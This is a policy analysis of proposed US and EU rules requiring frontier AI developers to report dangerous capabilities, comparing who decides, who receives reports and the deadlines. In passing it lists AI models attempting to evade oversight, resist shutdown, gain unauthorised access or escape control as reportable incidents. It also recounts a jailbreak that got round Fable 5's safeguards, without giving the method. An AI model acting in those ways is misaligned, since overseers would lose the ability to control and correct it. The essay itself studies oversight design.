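The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that overly broad definitions of what companies must report could produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones. The forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It would limit compulsory reports to clearly defined incidents and leave most early warning signs to voluntary sharing. Its members have already agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another.

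The forum has an obvious interest in keeping compulsory reporting narrow, but over-reporting is a real problem. O'Brien and colleagues support compulsory reporting, and they also expect companies to report too much if they fear punishment for reporting too little. They cite the CyberTipline, the US system for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives.

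A capability-reporting scheme would be much smaller, though. O'Brien and colleagues expect most early reports to come from five to ten companies that test their models about four times a year. If ten companies tested for six kinds of capability each quarter and reported every result, the coordinator would receive 240 reports a year. Even 1,000 reports would be fewer than 70 for each of its 15 staff. The estimate dates from 2024 and may now be too low, since Mehta describes AI capabilities as advancing in cycles of weeks to quarters. Members of the public could also submit many weak claims, so the coordinator might prioritize reports from companies and known experts.

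False alarms do the most damage when a report automatically triggers an expensive response. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends that a government-led project set its reporting threshold well below the threshold for stopping development. A mistaken report would then take up some staff time and require a few extra tests. Separating reporting from expensive responses is harder for biological capabilities, because the most useful response may be to delay a model's release, and a false alarm would then be expensive for the developer.

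Reports could also spread the knowledge they are meant to help restrict. Kolt and colleagues recognise that criminals might intercept them or that the intended recipients might misuse them. A first report can reduce this danger by describing what a model helped people do but omitting the instructions it gave them. The coordinator could then arrange for a few specialists to see the details in a secure laboratory.

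The design by O'Brien and colleagues allows wider access. Their suggested working group on biological weapons includes the health department and sixteen other government offices and advisory bodies, and they see an advantage in sending reports to the whole group. They would restrict some details to the coordinator or the group's lead agency, and for pathogens those details should include anything that could help someone repeat the result. Even a brief report carries some risk, because learning that a model has a capability may encourage others to look for it. But the developer's staff and contractors already know about the capability, so it makes sense to weigh the risk of telling a few more people against the risk of leaving defenders uninformed.

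The third danger, capture, is harder to prevent through the design of a report. Regulators can come to serve the companies they oversee, especially when officials hope to work for those companies later. Mehta's remedies include a waiting period before officials can join a developer, publication of private meetings, and enough in-house expertise for the regulator to check companies' claims itself. That expertise is difficult to build because much of it is inside the companies. O'Brien and colleagues budget $400,000 for each member of the coordinator's staff, which would make it easier to recruit and keep experts.

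Having several readers also helps, because an official who wanted to bury a report would also have to persuade a working group to ignore it. But dangerous findings need to stay within a small circle, so a second independent reader with security clearance may be a reasonable compromise for those.

Mehta also considers the opposite danger, that the state might abuse the information. A government could use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities for other purposes, or to punish companies that have fallen out of political favour. This risk is the best argument for sending reports to a body independent of ministers as well as developers. Mehta would restrict by law what officials may do with reports, make the scheme expire unless legislators renew it, and create an oversight board that includes developers and civil society groups. Developers on that board could object if a minister tried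 to misuse the reports, but their seats would also give them influence over the body that receives reports about them.

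## The case for telling a government department, outside evaluators or the public instead

Most American bills on AI reporting send reports to a cabinet department, usually Commerce, rather than to an independent public body. Several also rely on outside evaluators or on publication. Each choice has a serious argument in its favor. A department has secret intelligence and legal powers, an evaluator can look inside the company, and publication does not depend on any official to pass a warning on.

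### The Commerce Department's first attempt

The United States has already tried having AI companies report to a government department. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training the largest models about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their safety tests. The duty to report depended on training compute, so it began before anyone knew what the model could do.

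In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Every quarter, developers would have told the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which developers would have had 30 days to answer. This timetable suits training plans better than sudden discoveries, because a developer that found a dangerous capability just after sending its answers could apparently have waited until the next quarter to report it.

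Industry groups commented on the proposal, but Commerce never finalized it. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A rule based on an executive order can disappear when the president changes, which is one reason later proposals take the form of bills.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026, is the federal bill closest to the notification proposal. According to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the government has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. Moran's stated aim is to give the government the information it needs to act quickly, as quoted in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

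The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers above them. Developers of those models would then have seven days to report anything on the bill's list. Besides help with biological and other weapons, the list includes:

- capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software or critical infrastructure;
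- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can greatly speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes the consequences for security could be serious;
- attempts by a model to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- theft of model weights, or an attempt that had a credible prospect of success;
- near misses, in which luck or an outsider's actions prevented serious harm and the developer's safeguards did not.

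The clauses on weapons and cyberattacks cover what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. A developer therefore couldn't avoid reporting by arguing that its safeguards made a dangerous capability harmless, as it could under Schuett and colleagues' definition of a capability threshold. The clause on AI research covers only "unprompted" ability. People normally automate research by asking a model to do it, so a developer could argue that the clause doesn't apply to an ability shown on request.

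The bill's wording seems to let Commerce designate models either by name or by class, so much would depend on the regulations. If Commerce has to name each model, it must already know about a model before the developer has any duty to report on it. That would leave out the undisclosed internal models that supporters of notification worry about. If Commerce can designate a whole class, such as every model above a certain score, the duty would apply automatically to any model in that class.

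In the invented pathogen case, release is planned for day 30, and the seven-day reporting deadline could fall before or after it. If the early trial results on day 10 gave the developer a reasonable belief that it had something to report, the report would be due by day 17. If the developer had no such belief until the committee's conclusion on day 24, it could wait until day 31.

Commerce would then have 48 hours to inform ten members of Congress if a report presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days for other reports. The ten are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairs of six committees, including the two intelligence committees. A serious warning could therefore reach Congress within nine days of the developer's first reasonable belief, or sooner if Commerce required faster reporting.

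This gives the scheme some of the protection of an independent recipient, because the secretary would have to break the law to hide a report from opposition leaders. But the developer reports only to Commerce. The bill requires the secretary to "inform" Congress of each report but doesn't explicitly require sharing the report itself, so the secretary could still choose what to emphasise.

The public would hear very little, because the bill exempts reports from federal freedom-of-information law and state disclosure laws. Commerce could share them with intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. It could also demand records and compel testimony to find out whether a developer had withheld something. The penalty for failing to report is up to $2 million a day. A developer that withheld a finding for six weeks to protect a product launch would risk up to $84 million, which might not deter a company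 with billions in revenue.

### What a department knows and can do

The best reason to tell a government department is that it can have access to secret information. A developer can measure whether its model helps people make a pathogen, but it is unlikely to know whether a hostile group is trying to obtain that pathogen. Some tests also need classified material. Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill would have the Department of Energy, which oversees the US nuclear weapons laboratories, run standardised evaluations. Biometric Update reports that some of these would be classified.

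Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 uses the same advantage without requiring anyone to report. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says the order asks developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, are to develop classified benchmarks to identify which models deserve attention. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, describes the result as a voluntary, NSA-led programme for evaluating models' offensive cyber capabilities. The order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing.

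With government testing, a company no longer judges its own model. But if the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check whether a model has passed the threshold, and the developer may not know where the threshold is. The experts surveyed in 2024 wanted outsiders to be able to make this kind of check.

The American AI Security Act would make government review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them and before deploying substantially modified versions. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological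 or radiological weapons.

Deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so the bill amounts to licensing with a time limit. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. This protects companies from endless delay, but models would be released unexamined if the NSA were overstretched. A planned release triggers the review, so a developer that found a dangerous capability in a model it intended to keep for internal use would apparently have nothing to submit.

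Gottheimer presents the reviews as a way to deploy AI safely without stifling innovation (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*). He has also argued that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government (MeriTalk).

A department can also act on what it learns, using powers that evaluators and newspapers don't have. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of another model family to vetted partners.

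The main reply is that a developer that had watched the same episode might well hesitate before telling Commerce about an ambiguous test result. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, a legal technology company sued, and policy experts warned against improvised executive action. Commerce withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

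Moran's bill would protect such a developer less than it first appears to. It would bar using reports to regulate the developer, but the bar would not apply to action to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. Officials could defend export controls like June's on that ground.

Commerce also has competing interests, because it both promotes and polices American industry, and the president can dismiss its secretary at will. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The case concerns chips and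 proves no misconduct, but a department that receives reports about powerful companies would face similar pressure.

Not everyone who distrusts the companies shares this concern about Commerce. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organised the September letter to the Senate, had earlier urged the administration to vet new models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities. According to the Miami Herald, the group wanted CAISI, part of Commerce, to lead on mandatory requirements and Congress to create a permanent enforcement office there.

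The department's advantages justify giving it the report quickly, but they are a weaker reason for making it the only recipient, because an independent body could receive the same report on the same day and check whether the department acted on it.

### Evaluators who report on their client

The FRONTIER Act relies partly on outside evaluators. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. It would impose some duties on every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the heaviest on "very large" developers, defined as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

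Each very large developer would have to retain an independent verification organisation. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these verifiers after checking their independence from the industry, their methods and their staff's qualifications. A verifier could see unredacted records, question employees and examine models that the developer used only internally. It would judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks.

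The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the under secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not delay or soften the under secretary's copy. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate.

More urgent findings would have shorter deadlines than the six-monthly report. If new information or "emergent model capabilities" showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to report this to Commerce. If it determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

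Companies tend to interpret their own tests in whatever way is convenient, and an outsider with this much access is the best remedy. The verifier can examine the raw results and talk to the people who doubted them. The surveyed experts also preferred accredited third parties to state bodies for this job.

But the company would choose its own verifier, and a verifier that raises too many alarms may worry about losing the contract. To counter this, the FRONTIER Act would take away a verifier's licence if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. A cautious verifier would therefore put its doubts in writing. The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill would also shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Congress's audit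 office would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

Gottheimer's objection about capacity and clearances is harder to answer. There is no market for licensed verifiers yet, and the FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. After the first suitable licence is issued, very large developers would have up to a year to retain a verifier. Even if the bill passed early in 2027, the first assessment might not come until the second half of 2028.

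An evaluator also cannot order a company to stop, and any alert it sent to hospitals would carry no authority. Under the FRONTIER Act, its urgent findings go to Commerce, so the evaluator does not really replace a public recipient. It is better suited to deciding whether there is something to report.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, the AEGIS Act, with a similar division of labour. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report from October 2026 that company representatives had shown the bill to members of Congress. Evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

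Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would count those 72 hours from when it determined that the risk existed. But under Anthropic's draft, if CNA's account of it is exact, an evaluator that saw the danger in the first week of a three-month assessment could wait until the end to report it.

The two proposals also differ on whether the government needs a judge's approval before stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless renewed, and the developer could challenge an order before an administrative judge and then in court. Under Anthropic's draft, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Commerce would first have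 to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of access to its best models in June, so it has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, but it may be right that a judge would have prevented an improvised decision.

CNA reports that Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) stresses that the bill is an early, private draft. Under the policy framework behind it, the rules would cover only developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

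### Imminent mass harm as a trigger

The 72-hour duties in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft depend on catastrophic risk rather than a capability threshold. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same numbers but a shorter list of causes: biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control.

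A model's capabilities alone determine whether it crosses a capability threshold, but whether it poses an imminent risk of mass harm also depends on who can use it, whether any of them want to do harm, how well the safeguards work and how prepared the intended victims are.

In the invented pathogen case, the developer concludes on day 24 that the model gives novices substantial help, so it has crossed the threshold. But the model is still in the laboratory, the weights are secure and nobody knows of a would-be attacker. An evaluator could reasonably find no imminent risk and report nothing within 72 hours. If the developer released the model behind strong safeguards on day 30, the evaluator might still find none. The risk might become imminent months later, when a criminal group found a way around the safeguards. By then defenders would have lost months they could have used to improve the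 screening of DNA orders.

The limit to a "single incident" narrows the trigger further. If a model helped a hundred separate attackers injure ten people each, the total harm could be far above the definition's threshold even though no single attack reached it.

The FRONTIER Act's text is less clear than this contrast suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material possibility. An aggressive official could argue that any model able to help with a weapon poses a present catastrophic risk. A court would probably read "imminent" as requiring something more, but a verifier with 72 hours to decide would have little guidance.

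The legal test for suspending a model is demanding for good reason. Suspension can cost the developer a great deal, and a government that could suspend a model after any worrying evaluation result could easily abuse that power. Reporting burdens the developer much less and can have a lower trigger. A law creates a problem when it uses the suspension test for early warning too.

The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this mistake. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident do not require harm, and that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. In the commentary's view, the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. Large developers would also send the Department of Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their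 internal use of models, normally every three months.

Even so, these duties might not ensure that officials hear promptly about a newly discovered capability. The verifier's seven-day report comes closest to a notice that a threshold has been crossed, but it is required only when precautions have become inadequate. If the developer's safeguards were good enough for the new capability, the verifier would have nothing urgent to report, and officials might first hear about it in a quarterly summary or at release.

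The compute floor leaves another gap. The under secretary could raise the 10²⁶ figure but not lower it, so the bill might never cover a more efficient model with the same dangerous ability. A draft by U.S. Senator Mark Warner (2026) avoids this by defining a frontier model by its abilities. It covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. That definition would cover a small model trained on biological data, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether it applied to them.

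### Telling everyone

Publication avoids having to choose which official to trust. If a developer had to announce every threshold crossing on its website, hospitals, software companies, foreign governments and rival developers would learn of it at the same time. No minister or regulator could suppress the warning or ignore it unnoticed. Outside scientists could look for mistakes in the developer's tests, and voters could see whether the government had responded.

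The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this idea. A developer would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results by the time it deploys a new model. Very large developers would also have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each verifier's report. Anthropic's draft would also require public reports on new models.

Attackers can also read these reports. If a report says that a particular model gives novices substantial help with pathogens, criminals learn which product to try to misuse, and hostile intelligence services learn which company's weights are worth stealing. Defenders may need months to respond, while an attacker with access to the model can start at once. As with confidential warnings, the balance of benefit and risk is better for cyber capabilities than for pathogens.

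The timing of publication makes the problem worse. Publishing at release, as under the FRONTIER Act, gives defenders no head start. Publishing when the developer first discovers the capability gives defenders time to prepare, but it also gives thieves more time to try to steal the model, which the developer may not have finished securing.

The usual compromise is to publish a redacted version. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could redact details to protect public safety, national security, its cybersecurity or its trade secrets. It would have to say what kind of information it had removed and why, and send the full version to the under secretary at the Commerce Department. For a pathogen finding, the public copy would probably lack the important parts, so the public would have to trust Commerce, which would have them.

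Trade secrets are a weaker reason for redaction than pathogen protocols, and a company might claim confidentiality to hide embarrassing information. If redactions in a verifier's report look too broad, the FRONTIER Act lets the attorney general, and state attorneys general who choose to take part, ask the under secretary to review them. Members of the public could not request a review.

A confidential report could include the test results, while a public notice could give only the date, the broad category of capability and, later, what the recipient had done. For some biological findings even the category may reveal too much, and the recipient could publish only an annual count of reports. From 2028 the FRONTIER Act's under secretary would have to send Congress and the president an anonymised summary of safety incidents each year, but the bill does not require anyone to publish it. Moran's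 bill does not require any public reporting either.

### How the proposals compare

The FRONTIER Act has several rows below because it sends different information to different recipients.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Recipient | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A listed capability, behaviour, breach or near miss in a designated model | Developer | Commerce, which informs Congress | 7 days; Congress within 48 hours in the gravest cases | Government may respond to the threat; up to $2 million a day for failing to report |
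| FRONTIER Act: incidents | A critical safety incident | Developer | Commerce | 72 hours | Official review; up to $1 million a day for failing to report |
| FRONTIER Act: new doubts | An earlier favourable finding no longer holds | Licensed verifier | Commerce and the developer | 7 days | Developer must say how it will respond |
| FRONTIER Act: emergencies | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed verifier | Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours | Secretary may suspend the model |
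| FRONTIER Act: publication | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Developer | The public | At or before deployment | Public scrutiny; up to $1 million a day for failing to publish |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of mass harm from a listed cause | Registered evaluator | Commerce | 72 hours after the assessment | Commerce may ask a judge to suspend the model |
| American AI Security Act | Planned deployment of a covered model | Commerce rules define which models | NSA | Before deployment; 30-day review, extendable by 30 | Deployment generally depends on following NSA recommendations |
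| Order of 2 June 2026 | Planned sharing of an advanced model | Federal agencies, using classified benchmarks | Federal agencies | Voluntary; up to 30 days beforehand | No power to require a licence |

Only Moran's bill would require a developer to report a dangerous capability soon after discovering it, even if the developer planned no release and had adequate safeguards.

### After the midterm elections

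None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Moran's bill, H.R. 9477 in the US House of Representatives, was still listed as "introduced" in August. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

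The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump will still be president, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

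According to Lau and colleagues' November roundup, Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one. The version introduced in July, like Anthropic's draft, would override state rules on incident reporting more broadly. Moran co-chairs a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety, which may help him find Democratic support for another attempt.

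Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were working on a bill that sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell that would require prompt reports of safety and security incidents and counts dangerous cyber capabilities among them.

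Crowell & Moring also describe a plan from Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan, for an independent AI safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches. This agency would be closer to the recipient that Schuett and colleagues asked about than those in the other proposals. But a dangerous capability found in a company's own tests is not a breach, so the plan would need a separate duty for companies to report such findings to the agency.

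## Why companies have been more reserved

Private-sector respondents gave notification a lower score in the 2024 survey, but neither that survey nor any later one asked them why. The nearest evidence is what companies and trade associations have written about similar rules, mainly the EU's requirements for general-purpose models and American proposals for testing and incident reporting. They raised concerns about trade secrets, duplicated paperwork and unpredictable government action. Companies are probably also concerned about lawsuits and the unfairness of thresholds that each company sets for itself, but this is an inference from the incentives that a notification duty would create.

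### Trade secrets and leaks

ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, commented on the first draft of the EU's Code of Practice about six weeks after the survey closed. ACT (2024) called the code a valuable step but objected that the documentation for the AI Office could disproportionately burden small and medium-sized firms. It asked for standard templates, lighter requirements for smaller companies and for lower-risk models, and permission for small firms to redact sensitive proprietary information.

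Most of this has little bearing on notification, because a small app company is unlikely to train a model that comes near a capability threshold. The request for redaction is relevant, though, since a frontier developer could ask for the same thing. How much redaction would weaken a notice depends on what counts as proprietary, because an official needs the test results but not a description of the model's architecture.

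*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, says even the amount of compute used in training could be "highly sensitive information". It also objects to updating a model's transparency paperwork after every small modification, arguing that this could expose sensitive data and discourage safety improvements.

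In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued that the EU had not yet shown it could protect secrets such as a company's forecasts of what its future models will be able to do. He said an insecure store of forecasts at the AI Office would help attackers decide whom to hack and what to look for. He suggested that the EU set up a secure facility and screen the staff who would use it before expecting companies to share more, though this was one of the recommendations he was least sure of.

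Much of what Brundage wanted to keep private would not be in a threshold notification anyway. He thought the EU should generally ask about capabilities, risk tests and safeguards, but not about the methods that produced the capabilities. That is close to the report that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for the US clearing house. But he also wanted companies to have some discretion over what they disclose about models that are not yet products, at least until their security improves. Dangerous abilities in unreleased models are what supporters of notification most want officials to hear about.

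For such a model, the developer could send a short notice giving the category of danger and let cleared officials read the test results on the developer's premises. The recipient would then hold little worth stealing. Developers also disclose a good deal themselves. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company's Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that this makes it attractive to malicious actors. After an announcement like that, thieves would learn very little from a leaked notice, so most of the risk from a leak falls in the weeks or months beforehand.

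### Lawsuits and enforcement

Companies may be reserved partly because they fear lawsuits, though this motive is easier to infer than to document. In the hypothetical pathogen case, suppose the developer reports on day 24 that its model gives novices substantial help, then releases the model with safeguards on day 30. A year later, a criminal gets around the safeguards and people die. The victims' lawyers would want the report because it would prove that the company knew about the danger before release.

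Shareholders might also want to see the confidential report a company gives a public body. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Investors could sue if a company's prospectus made a model sound safer than the report did.

To address this, Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour. A narrow version would stop lawyers from using the notice itself as evidence, but courts could still consider everything else, including the test results and the decision to release the model. A notification duty with this protection would add little to a company's legal exposure, because the test results would exist anyway and a court could usually order the company to hand them over. Skipping the test would therefore keep more damaging evidence out of court than withholding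 the notice would.

A safe harbour protects companies less reliably against the government. The one in Moran's bill has an exception for national security and public safety, and a report on a dangerous capability describes that kind of risk.

### The same finding in several places

Overlapping rules can require a company to report the same information to several authorities in different formats. Brundage pointed out that developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards and cover much of the information requested in the draft EU code. He wanted the EU to accept these and request only what was missing. He worried that inefficient compliance could damage safety's reputation inside companies and distract staff from more pressing problems. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) calls for a federal framework based on what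 state safety laws already have in common.

Cost is a weak objection from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Brundage estimated that a big developer already managing its major risks would need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer to meet the draft code's requirements for the riskiest models. His one exception, which has no equivalent in a notification duty, was the draft's target for engineering time spent on drawing out a model's abilities in the highest-risk tests. The target was 75% of the engineering time spent on the company's largest non-safety project.

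Conflicting definitions are a bigger problem. A pathogen finding in a well-safeguarded model could be reportable within seven days under Moran's bill but not urgently reportable under the FRONTIER Act, and the EU sets its own conditions. The company's lawyers would have to work through each definition in the same week that its scientists were working out what the result meant.

A common form would help, with a single deadline taken from the strictest rule that applies. But it would also put copies of a sensitive report in more offices, so a developer worried mainly about leaks might prefer to fill out separate forms.

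### Thresholds that each company writes for itself

Suppose two companies train equally capable models. One company's safety framework sets the biological threshold at substantial help to people with no training. The other's sets it at help that even trained biologists could not find elsewhere. If the law requires each company to report when a model crosses the company's own threshold, the first company may be the only one with anything to report. This more cautious company could then face inspections or a delayed release, which would give its managers a good reason to loosen the framework.

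The industry paper in the German register calls for better measures, though it does not make this argument. It describes capability tests as the best way to judge a model and compute as an imperfect substitute. But it recommends making the tests only an optional alternative for now, because benchmarks go out of date quickly and are not standardised. This fits the survey, in which private-sector respondents worried less than others about the limits of evaluations but still had some doubts.

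A public body could remove the unfairness by setting the trigger itself, as Commerce would under Moran's bill. Both companies would then have to report the same result. Developers would still try to influence where the trigger is set, sometimes through details that look minor.

Under the draft EU code at the time, for example, a company could avoid repeating the code's safety measures for a modified model if, among other conditions, the model did not outscore the original on any leading benchmark of general capability. The paper proposed applying this condition to only a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six. If all six counted, a modified model could beat the original in both autonomy and software engineering, probably the two most relevant to cyberattacks, and still meet the condition. Another condition would have narrowed this loophole by excluding modifications that the company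 could reasonably expect to raise general capabilities.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

A recent event supports companies' fear of unpredictable government action. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either version without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

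The published accounts link the order to a report from Amazon, not to anything Anthropic had reported. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) says that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Anthropic's own account also says the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report.

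Other accounts complicate this version but do not change the answer. A Reuters source quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* said Jassy was one of the technology leaders who raised concerns that week. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

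The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, while a source familiar with Anthropic's position told *Fortune* that the company had 90 minutes. A senior official blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns (quoted in Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

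Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, denied at a House hearing in July that the decision was based on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the rules did not require them to.

Anthropic learned little from the order itself. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* that it gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The letter probably named a legal ground without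 offering evidence. Export-control specialists cast doubt on that ground, telling Reuters that customers use these models remotely and that the regulations do not control remote access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had exposed only minor, already known software flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but some outsiders agreed with it. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the government to lift the order and to assess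 AI risks openly and scientifically.

This is therefore not an example of a company suffering for telling the government that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Amazon's finding concerned whether Fable 5's safeguards worked. Anthropic had already told the public that models of this class were dangerously good at hacking, and a duty to report threshold crossings would not have covered the jailbreak.

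Other companies still had reason to be nervous. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the US government and the UK's AISI for weeks before the release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, but this cooperation did not prevent the order. Nolan also describes growing unease about Mythos in national security agencies, which Anthropic's warnings may have increased. A developer could reasonably conclude that telling officials about a dangerous capability makes them quicker to act when something else goes wrong.

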